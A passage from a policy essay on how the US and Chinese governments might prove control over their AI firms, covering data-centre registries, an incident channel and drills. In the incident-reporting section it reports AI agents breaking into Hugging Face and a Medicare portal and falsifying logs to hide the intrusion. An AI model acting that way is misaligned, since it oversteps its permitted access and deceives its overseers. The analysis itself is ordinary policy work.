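If Washington had left only two sites off the registry, Chinese intelligence would need to know of 33 of the 42 sites to have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing both. This is a serious weakness, because two large sites could be enough to train a dangerous model.

A bigger difficulty is that sites missing from the registry are probably also harder for Chinese intelligence to find. Both governments may miss a small cluster of smuggled chips in a rented warehouse. Washington might also deliberately leave out the sites it has hidden best.

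Suppose there are 40 large sites and 10 hidden ones. Chinese intelligence has a 1 in 4 chance of knowing about each large site and a 1 in 50 chance of knowing about each hidden one, so it knows of about 10 large sites. The registry lists all the large sites and none of the hidden ones. It will pass the test unless Chinese intelligence has found a hidden site, so it has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of passing. The registry still leaves out a fifth of all sites, but the likelihood ratio has fallen from about 9 to 1.2. Finding 10 well-known data centres on the list should hardly change Beijing's estimate.

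Beijing would learn more by looking for obscure sites. Suppose an employee told Chinese intelligence about three small clusters, chosen more or less at random. If the registry left out half of all small clusters, the chance that all three would appear is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. These three sites would be almost as informative as the 10 in the original calculation. Beijing should keep its own list secret until it has received the registry, or Washington could make sure to include those sites.

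A site may be missing from the registry because the company hid it from Washington or because Washington hid it from Beijing, so a missing site does not necessarily mean that Washington lacks control. A missing cluster on an air force base suggests that Washington is keeping it secret, and Washington may control it completely. A missing cluster that belongs to a small start-up is better evidence that Washington did not know about it.

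### The danger of giving a rival a target list

A government has reason to fear that a registry that helps a rival count its data centres could also help the rival attack them. Barnett says that in extreme cases governments might have to use military force to disrupt AI development that broke an agreement. A rival could also use the registry to choose which substation to sabotage or which building to steal an unreleased model from.

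Most AI computing power is in relatively few big data centres, and a rival with good satellites has probably found them already, so sharing their addresses gives away little. The government could share those addresses and leave out floor plans, power connections and the names of models. Listing small sites that the rival had not found is riskier, but those entries would also be the most useful evidence of control.

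Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But each also had missiles on submarines that the other could not easily find, so knowing where the other's land-based missiles were did not make an attack safe. A country that had registered all its large data centres would have no hidden reserve of them.

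Delay would make it safer to report training runs, but not buildings, which would still be in the same place six months later. To show that they knew about a run at the time, officials could give Beijing a digital fingerprint of the registry entry when they learned of the run, as they could with a test report, and reveal the entry itself six months later.

The government could instead share only regional totals, such as the number of sites and chips in Virginia. Beijing could compare these with chip sales and electricity use. But it could not check whether a particular site was on the list, so it could not use the test with the 10 known sites.

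Washington could let Beijing check that the registry includes the sites Beijing already knows about, without revealing the others, by giving it a separate fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each entry. If the registry had 40 entries, Washington would add a long random number to each, so that nobody could work out an address by guessing, and give Beijing the 40 fingerprints. Beijing would then name the sites it knew, say 10. For each one, Washington would reveal the entry and its random number, and Beijing would recalculate the fingerprint and look for it among the 40. Washington could not add a site it had left out, because that site's fingerprint would not match any of those it had already handed over.

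Washington could cheat by filling the list with places it expected Beijing to name, including some with no AI chips. To discourage this, Beijing could pick a few of the remaining fingerprints at random and ask to inspect those sites, though Washington would have to reveal their addresses. The method also has a drawback for Beijing, since naming a site reveals to Washington something about what Chinese intelligence has found.

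## Why few such signals have been tried

Neither government appears to have offered the other a registry it could check, or taken any other action towards an AI company mainly so the other would notice. Washington said it restricted Fable 5 because of security risks, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic because the department wanted to use Claude without the company's limits. Beijing kept out Nvidia's chips to help Chinese chipmakers. Foreign officials who happened to be watching could learn something from each case.

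The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus is a partial exception, because Beijing reportedly wanted leverage before Trump met Xi. If so, the order was partly a message to Washington, but it was meant to strengthen Beijing's bargaining position, not to show that China could keep an agreement.

Neither government seems to have said publicly that it took any of these steps to reassure the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest on 10 November 2026, in a speech about the new AI dialogue with China. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But he was describing future talks, not a step Washington had already made a company take. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese foreign ministry's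 account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Timing partly explains why so few have been tried. A government has little reason to prove that it can keep a limit before anyone has proposed one, and Trump announced the joint guardrails only on 20 November. The older cases fit this pattern. China arrested hackers named on an American list in 2015, when a summit was near and sanctions seemed likely, and its 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs kept a promise to Trump. But American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, so they have had three years to think about what each would need to see from the other.

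### Beijing may have little to prove

Trump already believes that Chinese companies do whatever Xi says. If an American official is 90 per cent sure that Beijing has strong control over its AI firms, and Beijing then does something five times as probable under strong control as under weak control, his estimate rises to about 98 per cent. The same action would raise the estimate of an official who started at 30 per cent to about 68 per cent. If most of the Americans Beijing needs to convince are like the first official, the action would upset a company and barely change their estimates.

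Some European commentators share the assumption. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow their president but American ones may not follow theirs.

American specialists are less sure. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials have also dealt for years with Chinese exporters and chemical companies that Beijing could not or would not restrain. These Americans would learn something from evidence that Beijing had found a secret training run.

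Many American doubts are about Beijing's honesty, though, and proof of control would not remove them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community can't believe China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. They wonder whether its talk of practical applications is "a fake out" to hide a secret programme in the mountains. Someone who suspects this would be more worried to learn that Chinese laboratories always obey the government.

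Beijing might even gain from showing the limits of its control, because Americans would then find it easier to believe that an incident was an accident.

### Washington can't easily promise control

American presidents have often had less power over companies than they claimed. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, largely because the emergency law he used does not let a president restrict the exchange of information. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are information too. A judge has also struck down much of what the government did to Anthropic.

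A new US president can undo what the last one did. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for large training runs on his first day back in office, and he let the AI talks with China lapse. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but that they had not seemed particularly interested. This gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt any American promise that depends on who is president.

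An act of Congress lasts longer, but it still needs a president who will enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

These legal limits make it hard for Washington to promise control over its AI firms, but they don't explain why it has shown so little of the control it has. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of an order that rested on a novel reading of export law. No court stopped officials from publishing their reasons for the order. Chinese courts rarely overrule the central government, so legal limits do little to explain Beijing's behaviour.

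### Fear of losing the race

Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle" superintelligence, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, had told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers, who saw a race that only one country could win.

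Beijing has its own reasons to avoid a limit. The Brussels Times argues that China is catching up on models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so slowing down now would hold it back as these advantages begin to matter. Chinese officials also suspect American motives. At the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who were there. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

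Another opinion article, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* in The Indian Express, describes a collective action problem at two levels, in which companies can't slow down because of other companies and countries can't restrain their companies because of other countries. Whether evidence of control could help depends on what each government would do if it knew the other would hold back.

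Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival's companies will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 10*p*, so it should hold back when *p* is above 0.6. Evidence of control that raised its estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its decision from racing to holding back.

But suppose racing is worth 12 to the government when its rival holds back, because it could then take a decisive lead. Racing is now worth 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 6*p*, which is more than 10*p* for every possible *p*. The government will race even if it is certain that its rival's companies will obey, so no evidence of control could change its decision.

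People who think only one country can win the race are describing something like the second case. Trump has complained about American firms holding back while Chinese firms do not, and he has agreed to joint guardrails. Both fit the first case better. He may also view some limits differently from others, since a temporary hold on hacking models would reduce the United States' lead much less than a general slowdown would.

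Fear of losing the race is the most direct explanation, because the leaders have said they feel it. But it explains why they are reluctant to accept limits better than why they have not shown control. Washington kept the most capable public model off the market for 19 days, and Beijing kept chips from its own laboratories for months. Both governments had already made most of the sacrifices a demonstration would require, and they could have explained what they had done.

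### What a government gives away by proving control

Some evidence of control would reveal how the government obtained it. The Pentagon removed the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Hesai from a list of Chinese military companies after they took legal action. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) reports that some analysts suspected the Pentagon had enough evidence but did not want to risk disclosing classified intelligence in court. A government that had learned of a secret training run from an informer would also have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting its source. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks that even the planned incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

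Governments have less reason to keep secret the date of an order, the name of a model already on sale or the rule that officials used. Yet the White House has withheld its testing framework, which is reportedly unclassified. Both governments habitually keep secrets for domestic reasons, and they would probably have published little about these decisions even without a rival.

A government might also fear that proving it controls its companies would make it answerable for whatever they do. Article 8 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) seems to support this fear. Under it, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The articles were drafted by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that works for the United Nations. They are not a treaty, and the General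 Assembly only took note of them, but international courts often rely on them.

Article 8 applies when the state controlled the conduct in question, not merely when it could have. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But the court did not hold Washington responsible for the Contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. By that standard, if the Hangzhou start-up's agents carried out a break-in that no official had ordered, Beijing would not be responsible merely because it had the power to make the start-up shelve a model.

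Another duty could cause a government more trouble. In 1949 the same court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that had proved it knew about every large training run and could stop any of them would find it harder to deny that it knew about a dangerous one or could have prevented the harm.

Beijing has benefited from this kind of doubt before. The 2015 hacking agreement covered only theft that a government conducted or "knowingly" supported, and the White House memo of April 2026 left open the possibility that Chinese companies had copied American models without Beijing's approval. But no official in either country appears to have cited legal responsibility as a reason for hiding control. Americans who think Xi runs every company will blame him for an incident even if lawyers say China isn't responsible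 under Article 8.

Control can also look like preparation for military use. Kot traces how American officials came to doubt that they could tell Chinese civilian companies from military ones. From the 1990s Washington usually let civilian companies in China buy technology with military uses but refused military buyers. It became much more restrictive as Xi tied private companies more closely to the state and the armed forces. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities on the American trade blacklist for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

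So Beijing has some reason to fear that another display of control would bring new sanctions on its companies. But Kot admits that hostility towards China could have caused both the suspicion and the restrictions. The thesis also leaves open how Chinese officials see American companies. And Beijing has not tried very hard to look less powerful, since it openly made the "fusion" of military and civilian industry a national strategy.

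### Nobody has the job

Trade officials have led the AI talks. In September 2026 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed trade and AI at the same meeting, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

None of these three men runs an office that tests models or approves releases. CAISI, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the CAC produce most of the evidence the other side would want, but their main tasks are domestic or commercial. Neither government appears to have an office responsible for choosing which of these agencies' decisions to show the rival, or for interpreting the rival's decisions. Intelligence agencies presumably do some of the interpreting, but they don't publish their conclusions.

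The two governments have settled little about the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its big AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to do so. If companies obeyed that requirement even when a report embarrassed them, their compliance would be some evidence that the government controls them.

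Putting AI and trade in the same talks also makes any signal harder to interpret. If Beijing held back a model a week before tariff talks, American negotiators could take the delay as a bargaining chip that Beijing would withdraw if the talks went badly. The American government is also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ, so a Chinese official may not know whose policy an order to an American company represents.

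Still, governments have sent signals without a special office. China did so with the hackers in 2015 because a very senior official had orders to prevent a crisis before the summit. The lack of an office is therefore partly a sign that leaders haven't wanted to show control, since they could give someone the job within days. Trump has promised a new AI adviser and an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to LB.ua, and he could give them this task.

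### Which reasons matter most in each country

No official has publicly explained why so few of these signals have been tried, so the ranking of reasons below relies on judgement. It gives more weight to what leaders have said and done than to motives they could have but have never shown. Rank 1 is the most important reason.

| Reason | United States | China | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
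| Leaders fear losing the race | 1 | 2 | A limit narrow enough to leave the rest of the race alone |
| Control is hard to promise | 2 | 7 | An act of Congress that the courts uphold and the president enforces |
| Nobody has the job | 3 | 5 | A named official on each side |
| Proof exposes secrets | 4 | 4 | An agreed short notice with no technical details |
| The rival already assumes control | 5 | 1 | A Chinese company that openly defies Beijing |
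| Control looks like military use | 6 | 3 | Orders that restrict the armed forces' use of a model too |
| The state might have to answer for its firms | 7 | 6 | An agreement that reporting an accident does not admit responsibility |

Trump's dislike of binding rules comes first in the list of American reasons partly because it contributes to others. He has not asked Congress for the power to delay a release, which leaves the government's legal authority in doubt. He has also had little reason to appoint someone to demonstrate a power that he says the country doesn't need. The joint guardrails could change this quickly. If American negotiators had to write down what each country's companies may not release, they would also have to explain how Washington would stop an American company from releasing it.

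The case that American assumptions are the main reason China has tried few such signals is less direct, because no Chinese official seems to have said that Beijing relies on those assumptions. The argument is that Beijing would gain little by trying to convince Americans who already believe Xi controls China's AI companies. Detailed guardrails would weaken this reason too. Once American companies had to hold back on the assumption that Xi could restrain Chinese ones, Americans who speak loosely about his power would become more careful and start asking what the CAC knows about a particular laboratory.

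Some of the reasons for not trying such signals could become stronger. A court could rule against the next export order, or a rival could treat an accident as a deliberate attack because the government had just shown how well it controlled its companies. After either event, few officials would want to repeat the demonstration.

### The case for not trying

Governments may be right not to send these signals if their rivals would dismiss them. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry described it as fearmongering and the state-run *Global Times* described it as a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times. American officials can be just as dismissive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said on Fox News that nobody could check whether China was honouring a promise about AI, and concluded that "we don't have trust and we can't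 verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

An official with Sacks's view would also be wary of a Chinese demonstration. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington has come to believe that some earlier agreements with Beijing, including the one on hacking, put American companies at a disadvantage. If Beijing conspicuously stopped one company, an American official might suspect that it was preparing to ask for concessions.

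Some people who favour cooperation also see little use for such signals. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that experts from the two countries exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without binding commitments. They think this is more realistic than formal agreements or matching concessions. Such an exchange would not require either government to prove much control over its companies, because neither would be relying on the other's companies to exercise restraint.

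But suspicion rarely makes evidence worthless. In the earlier example, a government with strong control delayed one model in ten and a government with weak control delayed one in a hundred, so a delay had a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose the rival suspects that a weak government would stage delays for another four models in a hundred. The ratio falls to 0.10/0.05, or 2, so one delay still doubles the rival's odds that control is strong.

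Beijing's reaction to Amodei's proposal is also a poor guide to how it would treat evidence of government control. Amodei is a company executive, and he had combined the proposal with a call for tighter export controls on China, so Chinese officials had good reason to reject it. The Fudan scholars who wrote about the Fable 5 order distrusted American motives but accepted that Washington could make Anthropic obey.

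The more serious worry is that a rival may believe a demonstration of control only when it counts against the government that made it. Beijing could dismiss an American demonstration as staged when deciding whether to trust an agreement, then cite it as proof that the next accident was deliberate. A government that expects this has good reason not to provoke a fight with one of its companies just to impress its rival.

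A government has much less reason to hide an order that it gave for its own reasons. Once Washington has stopped a model, it has already upset the company and its customers, and publishing the date, the rule and the result is unlikely to upset them much more.

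## Planning a sequence of signals and checking whether it worked

A government could begin to show that it controls its AI firms by responding to incidents, without first starting a dispute with a firm. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, and to use it each government will sometimes have to find out what a company's AI agents did and make the company stop them. If the other government can check the result, it will learn something about that control from work both have already promised to do.

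A plan for doing this has seven steps, each with a choice to make:

| Step | Main choice | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one part of control to show | Knowledge or compliance | Knowledge is easier to show because no firm has to lose much. Compliance matters more to a limit on releases. |
| Record the rival's present estimate | Ask its officials, or infer it from what they do | Asking is quicker, but officials may shade their answers. Their actions are harder to fake but have many motives. |
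| Secure the legal power | A new law or an existing power | A law lasts longer. An existing power is available now. |
| Announce the rule before the test | One-sided or reciprocal | A one-sided rule needs no negotiation. A reciprocal one gives both sides evidence and is easier to defend at home. |
| Act | One firm or all | One firm is quicker and easier to follow. Including all of them shows reach, and that favourites are not exempt. |
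| Give the rival evidence it can check | Public or private | Many more people can test public evidence. Private evidence protects secrets and companies. |
| Measure the estimate again | Soon or later | An early change is easier to trace to the signal. A later measurement shows whether it lasted. |

### The incident channel so far

The two governments have moved slowly from general talk towards setting up a channel. During their Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

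The White House and China's State Council described the September agreement on the channel and a regular AI dialogue in almost the same words, though the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

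Bessent's speech of 10 November mostly described future talks, including exchanges on testing models and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he didn't say whether the channel was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to the Chinese account quoted by CNA. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides agreed in principle to explore the channel, which is weaker than the September wording. Bessent later claimed that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump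 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the round took place. On 3 December, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting days away, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

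The channel still lacks a public definition of an incident and a named office at either end. This is a problem for diplomats, but it also lets either government propose details that would make the channel useful as evidence of control.

### What to show first, and what the rival believes already

Washington might begin by showing that it can identify which American company's agents are behind some suspicious activity. Beijing could check the answer against its own records. It would be harder to show this way that companies obey Washington, because a company loses little by switching off one stray agent.

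Before sending any signal, American officials should write down what they think Beijing believes. For example, they might estimate that Chinese officials see a 50 per cent chance that Washington could name the right company within a day. They should also write down what they would expect to see if Chinese officials came to think that chance was higher. Otherwise, they may later take any friendly remark as proof of success.

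Outside specialists can help with the estimate, though their comments are often too general. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told VOA that she did not expect China's assessment of the United States to change much after the November elections. An American planner could not learn from this how much control Beijing thinks Washington has over OpenAI.

A signal also needs a sender whom the rival recognises. Guo Shan told CNA that China doesn't really know whom to talk to in Washington. If the Commerce Department answered an alert and the Pentagon contradicted it the next day, American control could look weaker even if the first answer was correct. Each government should name one office to answer alerts and give it authority over the others for this purpose.

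### A duty on firms to report

Paul Triolo thinks each government must first require its AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it hasn't heard of. He told VOA that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. An AI agent getting into websites without permission in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel, he said.

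The incidents of 2026 support him. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents that used OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty to report would not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. Companies also need a duty to monitor their agents closely enough to detect such attacks.

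The Australian government portal that OpenAI's agents hacked reportedly belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude from this delay that no American official had made OpenAI tell Australia sooner, either because officials didn't know or because they couldn't or wouldn't hurry the company. Australia is a close American ally, so Beijing would hardly expect a faster warning for itself. The delay could still have innocent reasons. The company may have needed time to work out what the agent had done, and its lawyers may have wanted to check every sentence.

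The delay is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would obey an order. If nobody had ordered the company to report within a day, taking longer was not disobedience. Washington would learn more about its control over AI companies, and could show Beijing more, by setting a deadline and seeing which companies met it.

A California law in force since January 2026 already gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, and Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. It is unclear whether either duty covers an agent that breaks into a foreign website without injuring anyone. Also, if Washington had to answer Beijing within 24 hours, a company could meet California's deadline and still make that answer two weeks late.

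The deadlines therefore have to fit together. If a government has promised its rival an answer within 24 hours, it might give companies 12 hours to answer its questions and keep the other 12 for checking. Companies should also have a lower threshold for telling the government than the government has for telling the rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Nobody knows at first how serious an incident is, so a company that waited until it was sure of such harm would report too late.

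Severe penalties for an incident would give companies a reason to hide it. A better rule would treat early reports leniently and punish concealment heavily. A government could then show its rival how many incidents the responsible companies had reported before a victim or journalist noticed. If Beijing had independently traced ten break-ins to American companies and Washington already knew about nine, Chinese officials would have some reason to think the duty to report was working.

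### Announcing the rule before the test

The government should publish the reporting rule and its deadline before the first test. If officials announce the deadline only after a company has answered, they can always choose one that the company met. The rule should apply to every large developer, including those close to the leader. Foreign officials could read it without learning anything secret.

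Washington could adopt such a rule without Beijing's agreement, and would benefit from hearing about American companies' accidents even if the incident channel never opened. Reciprocity matters more for tests of the rule, because each test exposes something about how the tested government works. Trump would struggle to defend letting Chinese officials test American companies if American officials could not test Chinese ones. But if the tests are reciprocal, either side can end them by withdrawing.

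A reasonable compromise is a one-sided reporting duty followed by reciprocal drills. Sputnik reported that China's foreign ministry sees the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance but has said it will keep in contact with Washington through the bilateral dialogue. The two governments could agree on drills in that dialogue without waiting for other countries.

### A drill with three deadlines

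Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained to VOA that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. He was talking about military AI, but a drill would provide similarly concrete scenarios for the incident channel.

Suppose each government may test the other twice a year. American officials build a website that looks like a hospital's booking system. They open ordinary customer accounts with a dozen Chinese AI companies and pick one at random, the Hangzhou start-up. Its agent behaves suspiciously on the fake website without harming anyone.

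At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Americans report the activity to Beijing. They label the message as a drill so that nobody mistakes it for an attack, and they say when the agent visited and which network addresses it used. They don't name the company. Beijing must identify the company by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, halt the activity by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and supply evidence by the following Monday.

A Chinese official would probably trace the addresses to a cloud company and ask who had rented those computers. The cloud company would name the start-up, which would have to search its records for the right customer. Two private companies would have to answer the government overnight. The Americans already know the correct answer, and they can watch their own website to see whether the activity stops.

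An American analyst should decide in advance what each outcome would mean. With invented probabilities, and an even chance of strong or weak control at the start, the results might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability under strong control | Probability under weak control | Belief in strong control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right company, all deadlines met | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| Right company, but late | 0.25 | 0.35 | 42% |
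| Wrong company | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% |

A late answer lowers the estimate only a little, because even capable governments are sometimes slow. Which deadline Beijing missed can suggest the reason for the delay. If it took three days to find the start-up, officials probably lacked information. If it found the start-up on Monday evening and the agent was still running on Thursday, the start-up may have resisted. If the evidence was late, security officials may simply have been arguing over what to let the Americans see.

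Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret, because governments often stop talking for political reasons. China and the United States have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. An unanswered message in those months would have shown almost nothing about the Chinese navy's control of its ships.

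If a drill took place during such a quarrel, the probability of silence might be 0.90 under strong control and 0.95 under weak control. Silence would then lower the analyst's belief in strong control from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. He should estimate these probabilities before the drill, or he will be tempted to explain away silence from a government he likes. An agreement to keep the channel open during disputes would make silence more informative.

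When Beijing tests Washington, a delay might instead come from an American company refusing to hand over customer records without a court order. If a judge issued one on Monday night and the company complied, Chinese officials would have evidence that Washington had legal authority over the company as well as knowledge of what it was doing. If the company was still in court a week later, they would learn that the reporting duty did not work when a firm resisted it.

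Even a completely successful drill would show only limited control. A government that can trace an agent after a warning may still not know which agents its companies will release tomorrow. Stopping one customer's agent also costs the start-up almost nothing. A harder drill could require the company to suspend its whole agent service for six hours on a busy working day, but the government would probably have to compensate it, which would make its compliance weaker evidence of control.

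The first of these limits may help a government persuade its rival that an incident was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other of this. A government known to be good at stopping agents after a warning, but not at preventing every accident, could still plausibly call an incident an accident. Handing over the company's records within a week would support its account.

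### How to catch a staged success

Beijing might do well in the drill because it had found out which company the Americans would use and could have the start-up's records ready on Monday morning. Suppose this advance knowledge would let a weak government meet all the deadlines half the time, instead of one time in ten. Success would then be only 1.2 times as likely under strong control as under weak control, and it would raise the analyst's estimate from 50 per cent to about 55.

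Choosing the company at random shortly before the drill and including obscure companies as well as famous ones both make this kind of preparation harder. If an answer arrives within minutes, before the cloud company could have searched its records, the Americans should look for a leak.

They should also hold back some of what they know. The first message might mention three visits to the fake website when the agent had made seven. If Beijing's evidence includes the other four, with the right times, it must have come from someone with access to real records. A government that had chosen a convenient company to blame could not supply those details.

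Some of the reports should describe activity that no Chinese company carried out. The correct answer would be that officials had searched and found nothing. A government that wanted a scapegoat would name somebody anyway. When China arrested hackers before the 2015 summit, American officials could not rule out that they were scapegoats. Both governments would have to agree beforehand that a few drill reports would be false and that neither would ever send a false report without the drill label.

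A real incident is harder to stage than a drill, and the company may have much more to lose. If a start-up had to shut down its most popular service because one of its agents had reached an American hospital, and American engineers could see that it was gone, the shutdown would be stronger evidence than several successful drills, though the drills would still have prepared the officials who had to act.

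### Moving from incidents to releases

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026), in an opinion article for Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, therefore argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. This is also a sensible next step for a government that wants to show control, because delaying a release costs a company far more than stopping an agent.

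The government could reuse much of what it had built for incidents, including the office that answers the rival, the companies' duty to respond and the practice of sending records that the rival can check. It could then report one release delayed under whatever testing law it had by then, giving the rule and the date. Exchanging lists of data centres should probably come later, because neither government can take back an address once it has shared it.

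The government does not need to take every step. If two successful drills do not change the rival's estimate of its control, officials should find out why before upsetting a company over a release. The rival may have assumed strong control all along, or it may doubt the government's honesty, which another drill would not prove.

### Measuring whether the rival changed its mind

The rival's negotiating demands are the most practical measure of whether the signals worked. Suppose American negotiators had insisted on inspectors inside Chinese laboratories before accepting any limit, but after two drills were willing to accept written reports within seven days. They would be relying more on Beijing's ability to make companies tell the truth. But negotiators also soften their demands when a president wants an agreement before a summit, so it helps to compare demands that depend on Beijing's control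 over its companies with demands that don't, such as those on farm purchases. If both soften in the same week, the drills probably had little to do with it.

Official assessments are slower but more considered. The State Department has described Chinese drug enforcement as "uneven and opaque", a judgement that could change over several years. If American reports began to describe Chinese AI enforcement as prompt, that would be a good sign for Beijing. But governments write public assessments partly to put pressure on other countries, and their secret ones may differ. China publishes fewer such assessments, so Washington would have to rely more on intelligence and on what Chinese officials tell it in private.

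A repeated survey of experts can detect smaller changes. Suppose researchers ask the same 40 American specialists every six months how likely Beijing is to halt a company's AI agents within 48 hours of a warning. The average answer rises from 45 per cent before the drills to 60 per cent afterwards. A friendly summit might have caused some of the rise, so the researchers also ask how likely Beijing is to stop a laboratory from publishing a dangerous model's parameters, which the drills did not test. The average answer to that question rises from 40 to 46 per cent.

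The 9-percentage-point difference between the two increases is a rough estimate of the drills' effect. It may be too low, because specialists who saw Beijing stop an agent could reasonably become a little more confident that it could stop a release. The larger problem is that these specialists don't run the government. Specialists in China might also hesitate to answer frankly about American or Chinese power, even anonymously. A survey is more useful if some respondents brief officials and if researchers survey the same people repeatedly.

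The rival's behaviour in a real incident would be more convincing evidence than anything it told a researcher. If Chinese officials found an American company's AI agents in a ministry's network and used the channel before publicly accusing Washington, that would suggest they expected a useful answer. But they might also do this to protect a trade deal. Serious incidents may also be too rare to show a pattern.

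Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that success would mean turning the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that presidents need not intervene in every dispute. This test doesn't depend on a crisis. For the incident channel, outsiders could check whether named officials answer it, meet the deadlines, and keep doing so after one of the presidents leaves office. These checks measure how well the channel works, so they are only indirect evidence of what either side believes.

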